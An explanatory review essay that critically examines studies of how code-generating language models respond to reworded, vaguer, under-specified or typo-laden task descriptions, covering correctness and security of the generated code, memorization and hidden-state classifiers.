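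An average has the opposite weakness, since gains can cancel losses. A separate team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), proposed a measure that avoids this in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*. They generated ten programs from the original prompt and ten from an edited one, counted how many passed in each set, and took the absolute difference. The average over all edited prompts is the "mutation bias". They applied it to 12,834 edited versions of HumanEval prompts and found that typing errors in variable names sometimes improved a model's results.

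Random variation doesn't cancel out in mutation bias either, so this measure also needs a baseline. If programs for a task pass half the time, two sets of ten generated from the identical prompt will differ by 1.8 passes on average. The team's opening example also changes more than the wording. Adding "Avoid the empty string" to a description raised the passes from three in ten to six, but it stated a condition that originally appeared only in the worked example.

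### The smallest edit that changes the program

Paul and colleagues started from the original description and tried rewordings increasingly different from it until the model's program changed its behavior, rather than making a fixed edit and counting failures. Their method, scenario domain analysis, needs a set of rewordings, a measure of each one's distance from the original, and a test for failure. A rewording counts as a failure if its program behaves differently from the one produced by the original description.

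The minimal distance to failure is the distance from the original task to the nearest rewording that fails. A rewording is safe if neither it nor any nearer rewording fails. The maximal safe distance is the distance from the original to the farthest safe rewording. Suppose a task has four rewordings at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and only the one at 0.35 fails. The minimal distance to failure is 0.35 and the maximal safe distance is 0.2. The rewording at 0.5 works but isn't safe, because a nearer one fails.

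For images, the maximal safe distance equals the minimal distance to failure, since there would always be another image at any distance in between. Descriptions differ by whole words, so the two distances can differ. Paul and colleagues prove that the maximal safe distance is never the larger of the two and that no rewording lies strictly between them. A model's robustness is then two numbers, the average of each distance over all tasks.

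For each task the search runs like this:

1. Replace words in the description with words of similar meaning, one at a time and then in combinations. The candidates are each word's nearest neighbors in GloVe, a model that places words close together if they occur in similar company.
2. Measure the distance from each rewording to the original, and sort the rewordings from nearest to farthest.
3. Generate a program from the original description.
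4. Generate a program from the nearest rewording and compare the two. A testing tool, EvoSuite, creates test inputs from both programs, and any difference in output is a failure.
5. If the programs agree, move on to the next rewording. Stop at the first failure, and record its distance and that of the last success.
6. If nothing fails, create more rewordings and continue.

The researchers applied this to 900 Java tasks (600 from textbooks and 300 from real programming work) and four models: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex (through GitHub Copilot), Llama 2 and Falcon. They repeated it with ten measures of distance, some based on shared words and others on meaning. Each task had 236 rewordings on average, but the search usually stopped after about 14 requests to the model.

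Gemini Pro was the most robust model and Codex was second, with Llama 2 and Falcon close together behind them. On one of the meaning-based measures, the average distance to failure was 0.53 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Codex, 0.40 for Llama 2 and 0.41 for Falcon. This ranking is uncertain because only 12 of 60 comparisons between pairs of models were statistically significant, and eight of those were between Codex and Falcon. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the gap between Codex and Falcon on the same measure is 0.10 in the table of averages and 0.004 in the significance tests.

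The models were less robust on harder tasks. Paul and colleagues grouped the tasks by cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the reference program and ranged from one to six. The distance to failure shrank as complexity rose, for every model and every measure of distance, with correlations ranging in strength from 0.71 to 0.99. By topic, the models were most robust on arrays and strings and least robust on multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures.

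They found that replacing two or three words with similar ones is enough, on average, to make a model produce an incorrect program. The number depends on how one measures distance. When distance was the number of replaced words, the search tried single replacements first, and the first failure had 1.1 to 1.4 replaced words on average, depending on the model. One word must therefore have been enough for most tasks.

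One reason not to read this as the effect of ordinary rewording is that GloVe's neighbors are often not synonyms, because words that appear in similar contexts can mean different things. Its suggestions for "character" include "protagonist". One of the paper's sample rewordings of a request to replace one character with another is "Publish a Java program to replace one specified portrayed made another character". Paul and colleagues deliberately allow such sentences because users also make mistakes, but few users make mistakes like this one.

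"Incorrect" is also too strong, because the comparison is with the program generated from the original description, which may itself have been wrong. A rewording that led the model from a wrong program to a right one would count as a failure. Most changes were probably for the worse, since the researchers found that the program just before the change was usually closer to the reference solution than the one just after it, but they note exceptions.

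The larger problem is that chance alone could end the search. Paul and colleagues report no repeated runs of the original description, and a search that stops at the first difference will eventually stop at a random one. If each new program had a one in fourteen chance of behaving differently for reasons unrelated to wording, the search would stop after 14 attempts on average, which is close to the observed number. That number also stayed between 13 and 17 whichever of the ten distance measures set the order, whereas a measure that tracked the changes that affect the model's output should have postponed the first failure. Harder tasks and weaker models probably vary more from run to run, so chance could also produce some of the pattern by complexity. Sending the original description 14 times and recording how often its programs disagree would show how much of the effect is due to wording.

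### Larger models and repaired prompts

Whether stronger models are steadier depends partly on the measure. In ReCode, the larger CodeGen models passed more tasks in the worst case. Averaged over all four classes of edit and both benchmarks, robust pass rose from 17.4 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model to 21.7 percent for the 16-billion-parameter model. But robust relative also rose, from 27.9 to 35.9 percent, so the larger model's results changed on more tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. A simpler explanation is that a weak model fails most tasks under any wording, so few of its results can change. GPT-J, one of the weakest models they tested, had the fewest changed results on HumanEval when they edited the docstrings.

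Relative losses, by contrast, make weak models look brittle. In *NLPerturbator*, InCoder lost 5.6 percent of its HumanEval score on average and WizardCoder lost about 2 percent, which Chen and colleagues treat as a real difference in robustness. In percentage points, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.9 and 0.8.

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode from Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript and tested six models. It also used stricter tests, because the original ones let faulty programs through. For example, one Java function was supposed to return the distinct numbers in a list in order. It passed the original tests, which used positive numbers, but gave the wrong answer for negative numbers.

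All six models did worse on the edited prompts in all three languages, by amounts that varied with the language and the edit. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones, and in several cases they were less robust. Edits that affect meaning reduced performance at least as much as edits to syntax, contrary to ReCode's ranking. In one example, a typo changed the function name `greatestCommonDivisor` to `grewtestCommonDivisor`, while the docstring still specified the greatest common divisor. A CodeGen model then replaced a correct algorithm with a loop that repeatedly subtracts one number from the other and returns the wrong result.

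Rabbi and colleagues then tried having a language model repair the docstring before another model wrote the code. This helped only marginally with simple edits such as typing errors, and it sometimes made results worse for edits to meaning. Rewriting docstrings to make them clearer had also lowered GPT-4o's pass rate in the *PromptResponse* experiment. Repair is probably difficult partly because many edits leave no visible error. A model can restore "chraacters" from the spelling alone, but "chain" is a valid English word, and a model given only the edited sentence has to infer that it replaced "string".

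## The same edits on short and on detailed descriptions

The HumanEval and MBPP descriptions behind most of these results are a sentence or two long. Real requests often also include examples, limits and an input format, which may repeat the information that an edit blurs or removes. To test whether this extra detail helps, Akli and colleagues made the same three kinds of edit to HumanEval and to LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each LiveCodeBench problem has a full prose description, constraints such as the largest allowed input, input and output specifications, and several worked examples.

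GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 3,651 edited descriptions, one of each kind for nearly all of the 1,219 tasks. Ten models then each wrote one program per description. Eight were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, have since been overtaken by newer models. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

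| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Condition removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Surface noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

(The −1.5 comes from the paper's text. The scores of the ten models average −1.05.)

Larger models were not consistently more robust to the edits. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 96 percent of HumanEval problems with the original descriptions, and each lost 9.7 points when the descriptions were missing a condition.

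Vaguer wording lowered scores less on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, even relative to the models' starting scores, which averaged 24 and 73 percent respectively. If it had removed the same proportion of successes on both benchmarks, the LiveCodeBench score would have fallen by 2.4 points instead of 0.2.

### Claude Sonnet 4, task by task

Claude Sonnet 4's results with vaguer wording show how many flips lay behind these net changes.

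| | HumanEval (164 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (1,055 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with original wording | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| Tasks repaired | 1 | 52 |
| Tasks broken | 12 | 64 |
| Score with vaguer wording | 89.0% | 49.9% |

On LiveCodeBench, the score fell by about one point, but 116 tasks, or 11 percent of the benchmark, changed result. Claude had originally passed about 539 tasks, and it failed 64 of those, or 12 percent, after the rewording. On HumanEval, it failed 12 of the 157 it had passed, or 8 percent. Rewording a detailed description was therefore more likely to turn a pass into a failure than rewording a short one.

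The pattern is similar when averaged over the ten models. Vaguer wording broke 19.5 tasks per model on HumanEval and 43 on LiveCodeBench, in both cases between 16 and 17 percent of the passing tasks. The two benchmarks differed in the number of repairs, which averaged 8 on HumanEval and 41 on LiveCodeBench.

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the 12 to 1 on HumanEval only 0.3 percent of the time, so the losses there are real. It would produce a split at least as uneven as the 64 to 52 on LiveCodeBench about 31 percent of the time, so that result is no evidence that vaguer wording is worse on LiveCodeBench.

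### New words or new names

The vaguer descriptions also renamed functions and parameters. For example, `intersperse` became `place_between`. To separate the two changes, Akli and colleagues tested a version of HumanEval with the new docstrings and the old function names. Claude solved one more task with that version than with the original (+0.6 points). When the names changed as well, it solved 12 fewer than with the original (−7.3 points), so its loss appeared only with the renaming.

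Other models differed. StarCoder2 lost 11.0 points to the new docstring and only 0.6 to the new names, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 3.1 and 9.1. On average, the docstring cost 3.9 points and the names 3.2. (These averages come from the scores, because the paper misprints the differences for one model.)

Akli and colleagues conclude that some models, especially small ones, use a function's name as a cue to recall a memorized solution. But some correct programs may have failed simply because the function had a new name. HumanEval's tests call a function by name, so a correct function called `place_between` will fail a test that calls `intersperse`. Akli and colleagues didn't change the tests and don't explain how they handled the new names. Most of the renamed functions must have been tested properly, or scores would have collapsed, but even a few mismatches would matter when the loss is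 only 12 tasks.

The share of programs that ran without error gives a partial check. With vaguer wording, it fell from 97.6 to 91.5 percent for GPT-5 mini, a drop of ten programs. The model solved only 12 fewer tasks in all, so naming errors could account for most of its loss. For Claude the share fell by one program, which suggests most of its failures were real mistakes. But Akli and colleagues don't define the measure precisely, and on LiveCodeBench it is almost always 0.1 points above the pass rate, which can't be right if programs that give wrong answers count as having run.

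This also affects the comparison between benchmarks. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same edits, lists LiveCodeBench as a benchmark whose programs read input and print output. Tests of such programs don't depend on a function's name, so renaming could lower a HumanEval score in a way that it couldn't lower a LiveCodeBench score.

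### Whether detail protects

Akli and colleagues attribute the steadier scores on LiveCodeBench to redundancy. If an edit removes a rule from the prose, a model may still recover it from the examples or the constraints. They support this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. On HumanEval, 60 to 86 percent of the attention went to the docstring. On LiveCodeBench, 30 to 50 percent went to the input and output format and the examples, which the edits had mostly left unchanged. They measured only the model's last layer at the last token of the prompt, so this is weak evidence about what the model used to solve the task.

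The idea is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in more than how detailed their descriptions are. LiveCodeBench problems are also harder and newer, while parts of HumanEval are in many models' training data. If models did better on HumanEval because they had seen the exact wording, any rewording would remove that advantage, however long the description.

MBPP's descriptions are even shorter than HumanEval's, but in the companion paper, vaguer wording lowered the same ten models' scores by only 2.4 points on MBPP, a third of the drop on HumanEval. Short descriptions are therefore not always sensitive to vaguer wording. Removing a condition lowered scores by 7.9 points, which is closer to the HumanEval figure and easier to explain, since a one-sentence description is unlikely to repeat the condition elsewhere.

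The edits may also have removed less important details from LiveCodeBench tasks than from HumanEval tasks. On 27 LiveCodeBench tasks, at least two models did better after a condition was removed, and in 20 of those the condition was a limit on the size of the input or on the values in it. Such a limit affects how fast the program must be, but often not what it must do. On HumanEval, the removed condition was more often part of the task itself, as with "between every two consecutive elements". If this pattern holds for the other tasks, many of the under-specification edits on LiveCodeBench removed nothing that a correct program depended on.

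A cleaner test would vary the amount of detail within one set of tasks. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote versions of each HumanEval task that range from minimal to fully detailed, and measured how the pass rate changes with detail. Rewording every version and comparing the drops in pass rate would show directly whether more detail reduces the harm from rewording.

### Whether familiar words mislead

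Worse descriptions sometimes led to better programs. Akli and colleagues propose that a familiar word, name or number can trigger a memorized solution to a different problem, and that removing it forces the model to work from the task itself.

Their main example asks for the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network without loops. The best route uses the roads on the network's longest path once and every other road twice, so its length is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path. In the worked example, the roads total 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 11. With the original description, the model's program subtracted only the longest single road, 4, and gave 14. GPT-5 mini then deleted the line stating that no road is longer than 10⁹, and the model's new program found the longest path and passed.

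Akli and colleagues suggest that the limit, together with a note in the example to "beware overflow", steered the model to a shortcut. (Overflow happens when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it.) But whole numbers in Python don't overflow, so a correct program doesn't depend on the deleted line. They also mistakenly describe the shortcut as correct for star-shaped networks, where every road meets at one city. The longest path in a star with several roads uses two of them. It is unclear what memorized solution the shortcut could have come from.

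A second example is a true rewording. A traveler holds money in several countries and can exchange each country's currency only for that of the next. The original description led to a program that worked backward from the last country, so it never carried money gained in one exchange into the next. When "currency" became "resource" and "countries" became "entities", the new program worked forward and passed. Akli and colleagues think the word "currency" suggested a financial calculation that people do in reverse. That may be right, but if the new wording had broken the program, they could have explained that equally well.

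They also classified 52 of the repairs that followed vaguer wording, all from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and all 54 of Claude's repairs after a condition was removed:

- For Qwen, the most common explanations were a renamed variable that broke a memorized pattern (14 cases) and a general term that led to a better method (14 cases). They found no clear cause in three cases.
- For Claude, the original limit had led to input-reading code that didn't match the tests (21 cases) or to the wrong algorithm (19 cases). They found no clear cause in four cases.

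These explanations come from comparing two programs after the fact, and only for tasks that improved. Qwen was also the most favorable choice, because vaguer wording repaired 17 more of its tasks than it broke, the largest net gain of the ten models. A stronger test would put the suspect word or limit back several times and check whether the error returned each time. In Claude's 21 input-reading cases, the algorithm was already correct, so those repairs have little to do with how the model understood the problem.

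### How many flips a rerun would produce

On LiveCodeBench, flips occurred in both directions in roughly equal numbers, a pattern that run-to-run variation also produces. Akli and colleagues report no reruns of the original descriptions. They set the temperature to zero and state that rerunning the experiment "yields identical results", but a temperature of zero does not guarantee that.

For GPT-5 mini, the setting itself is doubtful. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message in which the service rejects any temperature except the default of 1. *M-GATE* (2026) reports the same restriction for some other models when their reasoning mode is on. GPT-5 mini probably sampled its programs at random, then, and its flips on LiveCodeBench with vaguer wording split exactly evenly, 62 to 62. (The list of flips calls this model GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI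 product. The net changes match GPT-5 mini's scores, so the label is probably a mistake.)

The open models ran on the researchers' own hardware with greedy decoding and 16-bit numbers, and should have been steadier. Yuan and colleagues tested a general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 7B on LiveCodeBench, using the same number format on twelve hardware set-ups. Its text differed between set-ups for 16 percent of the easy tasks, 35 percent of the medium ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. But the standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 0.8 points on the easy tasks, 1.5 on the medium ones and 0.5 on the hard ones.

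*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes identical greedy reruns of four models on school mathematics problems, in which between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the results changed, about evenly in both directions. Vaguer wording flipped 8 percent of LiveCodeBench results, several times that share. But the share that changes without any rewording could be higher for code, because programs are longer than answers to school mathematics problems and have more places to diverge.

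Surface noise gives a rough baseline within the Akli experiment. The paper doesn't list the flips from surface noise separately, but its table on test coverage lists 1,001 repairs and 1,154 breakages across all three kinds of edit. Subtracting the flips from vaguer wording and removed conditions leaves 296 repairs and 338 breakages, consistent with the 0.4-point fall in score from surface noise.

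| Edit on LiveCodeBench | Repaired per model | Broken per model | Results that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 41 | 43 | 8.0% |
| Condition removed | 29 | 39 | 6.5% |
| Surface noise | 30 | 34 | 6.0% |

Typing errors and stray formatting flipped three quarters as many results as vaguer wording did, and nearly as many as removing a condition. If most repairs came from removing a misleading word or limit, typing errors and stray formatting should have repaired far fewer tasks, because they leave the words and limits in place. It seems more likely that a large share of the flips would have happened with any change to the prompt, or with no change at all.

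Akli and colleagues acknowledge that individual flips may be random, and look for tasks that improved in several models. With vaguer wording, 69 tasks improved in at least two models, but about 58 would have done so by chance if each model's repairs had been spread randomly across tasks. With conditions removed, 27 tasks improved in at least two models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Repairs outnumbered breakages by more than three to one on these tasks, but that ratio results from selecting tasks that had improved in at least two models.

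With vaguer wording, 15 tasks improved in three or more models, compared with about six expected by chance. This is slightly better evidence, and a few descriptions may contain a misleading phrase. However, a task that one model solves only some of the time is probably unstable for other models too, which could also make the same task improve in several models.

### Synonyms as a test of memorization

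Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, used rewording to test memorization more directly. They reasoned that a model that understands a problem should still solve it after a keyword is replaced with a synonym, while a model that recites a memorized answer may not. They had GPT-4o choose and replace up to three keywords in each of 750 LeetCode problems it had already solved. In one problem, "hats" became "headwear", "people" became "individuals" and "ways" became "methods".

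| Keywords replaced | Problems still solved |
|---|---|
| One | 93% |
| Two | 90.9% |
| Three | 90.7% |

Jo and colleagues treat the drop as evidence of memorization. But they chose problems that GPT-4o had already passed once, so the score could only stay at 100 percent or fall. GPT-4o probably passed some of them by luck and would have failed them on a second attempt with the original wording. Jo and colleagues do not report such an attempt. They also did not reword the 441 problems that GPT-4o had failed, so they could not see whether rewording turned any failures into passes.

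The detailed results don't fit memorization especially well either. If GPT-4o depended on matching remembered text, replacing a second and third word should have lowered its accuracy considerably further, and rare synonyms should have lowered it more than common ones. GPT-4o solved 95 percent of the problems when the new word was more common than the old one and 92 percent when it was less common, a difference that could easily be chance with about 340 problems in each group.

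In another part of the study, GPT-4o solved older medium and hard problems more often than recent ones. This is better evidence for memorization, because older problems are more likely to be in its training data. However, LeetCode has only three difficulty labels, so the recent problems may also be harder than older ones with the same label.

### Evolving rules that repair failures

In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) searched for rewording rules that could be applied to any description and would reliably turn failures into passes. Each rule has an IF part that identifies a pattern in the text, a THEN part that gives a small edit, and sometimes an EXCEPT part for cases where the edit would change the meaning. One rule rewrites mathematical constraints in plain English, so that "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The rules may restate or reorder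 information but may not add any.

The search works like evolution by selection:

1. Start with six handwritten rules.
2. Have GPT-4o mini apply the rules to a batch of descriptions, and have the target model write programs from the results.
3. Create new sets of rules. GPT-5 mini revises a set after seeing which tasks it repaired or broke, a random deletion removes one rule, or a merger combines two sets.
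4. Keep a revised or shortened set only if it solves more of 40 fresh problems than the set it came from. A merged set needs only to do best on at least one problem.
5. After ten generations, choose the set that solves the most of 100 reserved problems.

The researchers ran this search separately for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Codestral 22B, an open model from Mistral AI. They applied the rules chosen for each model to the tasks that model had failed in a test set of 300 LiveCodeBench problems. They also gave Codestral's rules, unchanged, to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The table compares using the rules with showing the model its own failed program and the error message. In the last column, GPT-4o mini first rewrites the description in light of the error, and the researchers apply the rules only if that fails.

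| Model | Tasks failed at first | Repaired from the error message | Repaired by rules alone | Repaired by rewriting, then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 194 | 4.6% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 190 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 27.8% | 36.1% | 44.4% |

On 300 problems from APPS, an older collection of programming problems, the rules alone fixed 8.2, 13.8 and 27.8 percent of the three models' failures.

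The transfer to Claude is encouraging because the search did not use that model. But Akli and colleagues did not try rerunning the failed tasks unchanged or paraphrasing them arbitrarily, and either would have repaired some of them. The earlier LiveCodeBench experiment gives a rough idea of how many, since deliberately vaguer wording repaired about 6 percent of the tasks that Qwen and Codestral had failed there. The evolved rules therefore seem to do two to four times as well as an edit not meant to help.

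The comparison is only rough, because the same two models passed 35 and 37 percent of LiveCodeBench problems in the later experiment but 21 and 23 percent in the earlier one. That difference is too large to be sampling error. Some LiveCodeBench problems ask for a function and others for a program that reads input, and the later paper distinguishes between them. The earlier experiment may have rejected some otherwise correct solutions because they handled input in the wrong way, which would fit the 21 input-reading errors among Claude's repairs.

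Four kinds of rule emerged for both models on both benchmarks:

- explain technical terms briefly;
- turn mathematical symbols into plain English;
- complete descriptions that say what to do in only one of two cases;
- replace specific function names with neutral ones.

Only the neutral names fit the idea that familiar cues mislead a model. The first three make a description more explicit, whereas vaguer wording seemed to help in the earlier study. Explaining a term or filling in the second case may also add information missing from the original, although the rewriting was not supposed to do so, and Akli and colleagues concede that it may have subtly changed the meaning. The handwritten rules also mattered, because when the search started without any, it produced the rule about symbols again, but its rules did not improve results on the test problems.

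The reported gains also don't account for any harm to tasks that already worked, because the researchers applied the final rules only to failures. That is reasonable for a user who has tests and can keep a program that passes them, but someone without tests would have to reword every description. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 228 of the 300 LiveCodeBench problems with the original wording, and the rules alone fixed 26 more. If the rules also broke 12 percent of its passing programs, the rate at which vaguer wording broke Claude Sonnet 4's, 27 programs that had worked would now fail.

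## One-character edits and the security of generated code

A program can do everything its task asks and still be open to attack, so correctness tests alone can't show whether editing a task description makes the generated code less secure. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) investigated this in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, using edits as small as one character.

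They used the benchmark from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaws. Each task has functional tests, which compare the program's output with the expected output, and security tests, which attack the program and check the effect, for example whether a hostile input makes it run for too long. Both sets are necessary because a function that does nothing has no vulnerabilities but also doesn't do the task.

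Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to each task, one that passes both sets of tests and one that passes only the functional tests. The pair shows that the task has a secure solution and that ordinary testing would miss the flaw. The descriptions never ask for security, although they may mention that an input comes from a user. (Human programmers often leave out protections too when nobody asks for them.)

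Sternfeld and colleagues tested three open models on 108 of the tasks. The table shows the results for unedited prompts, with the percentage of programs that worked first, then the percentage that both worked and were secure.

| Language | CodeLlama 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
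| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

### Eighteen edits at every position

The researchers edited every token of every prompt in 18 ways, six of each kind:

- replace one character with a random letter;
- replace three characters with random letters;
- replace the whole token with one of the ten tokens that the model represents most similarly.

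The first two kinds are surface noise, unless they damage a name or value the task depends on. The third is sometimes closer to rewording. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical task had about 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions.

Sternfeld and colleagues set the temperature to zero and first generated three programs from each unedited prompt. They report that the three programs gave mixed results in only 2 of 324 cases (108 tasks for each of three models). If the same prompt almost always gives the same result, run-to-run variation can't explain a position where most of the 18 edits break a program that worked.

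The true number of mixed cases must be higher than two. Qwen3-Coder's 61.7 percent on 20 C tasks is 37 programs out of 60, and 37 is not a multiple of three, so at least one task had a mixed result. The same reasoning applies to eight of the 15 combinations of model and language, so there are at least eight mixed cases, which is still a low share at 2.5 percent.

However, three runs per prompt are too few for one of the study's main measures, which counts a task as affected if at least ten edits, or about one in 200, changed its result. If every task gave a stray result once in 200 runs, a typical task would reach ten changes by chance, but the baseline check would find only about five mixed cases. A threshold of 50 edits is safer because random variation large enough to reach it would have produced about 20 mixed cases. Many tasks still reached this threshold for changes in whether the code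 worked, but fewer did for changes in security alone.

A temperature of zero can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If the model is almost equally likely to write a secure program or an insecure one, it will keep writing the same one until an edit changes which is more likely. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs per prompt, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. Every combination of model and language still had tasks on which some edits significantly changed the results. These effects must have been large, since even a fall from ten passes in ten to five has a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction.

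### A stray letter and a missing path check

One task asks for a Python function that unpacks a tar archive (a bundle of files) into a given folder. The function should return True if it succeeds and False "otherwise, if any error occurs". The edit replaced the comma after "otherwise" with the letter V.

Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that checks where each file in the archive would go and unpacks the archive only if every file would land inside the folder. When the prompt had "otherwiseV" in place of "otherwise", the model wrote a function that checks only that the archive and the folder exist before unpacking everything. An attacker could name a file `../../etc/passwd`, where each `..` means "go up one folder", and this second function would write it outside the intended folder. The stray letter removed no information about files or paths, and the description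 repeats the rule about returning False further down.

The first program is not fully secure either. It compares paths character by character, so if the intended folder is `/home/data`, a file bound for `/home/data-old` passes the check. Like the functional tests, the security tests cover only specific cases, so they can miss flaws like this one.

The insecure version is also more common. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on CWEval's unedited prompts and inspected programs from several model families. The Python programs for this kind of task unpacked the archive without filtering its contents. DeepSeek-Coder's path check was therefore unusual, and a small edit to the prompt may have been enough to make the model produce the common solution instead.

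In a second example, Qwen3-Coder was asked to write C++ code that lists the files in "a user-provided directory path". Its original code safely passed the path to the listing command as a separate argument. After an edit turned "path" into "LotY", the code inserted the path into the text of a shell command, so an attacker could add a second command to the path and have it run. Sternfeld and colleagues say the edit removed the cue that the path was untrusted, but this is doubtful because "user-provided" was still in the sentence and also appeared in the parameter's description.

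### Which positions and models were most sensitive

On average, harmful edits became more common through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle, which is mostly the task description, and became rarer toward the end. At most positions where an edit could affect security, only a few of the 18 edits changed the result, so the effect depended on the replacement as well as the position.

At a few positions, at least 70 percent of the edits changed the result. These tended to be parameter names and the values in worked examples. In one C task, the program builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user's prefix. Changing the example values made Qwen3-Coder drop its check on each character of the prefix. In a similar Python task, edits to the words "user ID" or to the example value `aBc123` made the same model add a check it had originally left out, which made the program secure.

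Those edits also change the prompt's meaning. The value `aBc123` appears once as an input and once in the expected output, so changing only one copy makes the example wrong.

In *The Language of Security* (2026), Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from 150 descriptions. The generated Python code was vulnerable more often when the missing phrase came from a later sentence, with rates of up to 100 percent. But only long descriptions have a sixth or seventh sentence, so the high rates may come from the tasks those descriptions cover rather than from the position of the missing phrase.

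Of the three main models in the Sternfeld study, Qwen3-Coder was the least sensitive to edits and also wrote the most secure code before any edits. Larger models were not always steadier. In a supplementary test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B was more sensitive than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, although the smaller model's code was already less secure in most languages, which left less room for edits to make it worse. In Python, edits affected many tasks, but only a small share of the edits to each task had an effect, while in Go they affected fewer tasks more strongly.

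Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that edits do more harm than good. They compare the share of passing tasks that edits broke with the share of failing tasks that edits repaired, which makes weak models look worse. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 tasks, and an edit replaces a random tenth of the results with new ones that have the same 20 percent chance of passing. On average, the edit will break 8 percent of the passing tasks and repair 2 percent of the failing ones, but both amount to 1.6 tasks, so there is no net harm.

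None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. Sternfeld and colleagues needed access to the models' internal states, which companies don't provide for closed models, and generating so many programs with very large models would have been too expensive. Newer models write more secure code from unedited prompts, but Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 13 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked and were still insecure. They didn't edit the prompts, so we don't know whether these models are also less affected by small edits.

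### Predicting insecure code from the model's internal state

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. Sternfeld and colleagues took the numbers for the prompt's last token, before the model had written any code, and trained small classifiers to predict from them whether the program would both work and be secure. They built a separate classifier for each combination of model, language and weakness where at least a tenth of the edits changed the result. They trained each one on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

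They measured the classifier's success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a random prompt that led to a secure working program than to a random one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of weakness | What a secure program needs | Mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling, such as unsafe file paths or database queries | Usually an extra check or cleaning step | 0.753 | 0.640–0.857 |
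| Insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption key | Usually one safer setting | 0.674 | 0.584–0.761 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines a function's overall structure, including any checks, before it starts writing, but selects an individual setting only when it reaches that point in the code. This explanation is plausible, and they propose testing it by also reading the model's internal state while it writes. The difference between the groups of weaknesses is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the weaknesses by hand, and the groups' ranges overlap considerably.

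The classifiers' scores may also overstate how much they learned about security. Each position has eighteen edited prompts, and the researchers don't report keeping these together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they were separated, a classifier could have trained on most of the edits to a sensitive word and then recognized the remaining ones in the test set. Testing only on positions left out of training would show how much the scores depend on this.

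Predicting which tasks a model will solve seems easier than predicting which edit will break a given task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a similar method to predict correctness, not security, on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and reached an AUC of 0.881. Those tasks differ in difficulty, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. In the Sternfeld experiment, neither length nor difficulty helps much, because edited versions of one prompt are nearly the same length and describe the same problem.

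Such classifiers may not transfer well to new code. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that the best place to read the internal state changed from one benchmark to another. Detecting flaws in finished code is also difficult. The classifier in *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) reads a model's internal state while the model processes an existing C or C++ function. It was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and flagged 40 percent of the harmless functions.

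### From random letters to ordinary rewording

Sternfeld and colleagues tried roughly 700,000 edited prompts across the three main models. A search that large will find rare failures, but it doesn't measure how likely an ordinary typing error is to make a program insecure. People don't replace letters at random, and they correct many of their mistakes. The tasks are also ones where an insecure solution is easy to write.

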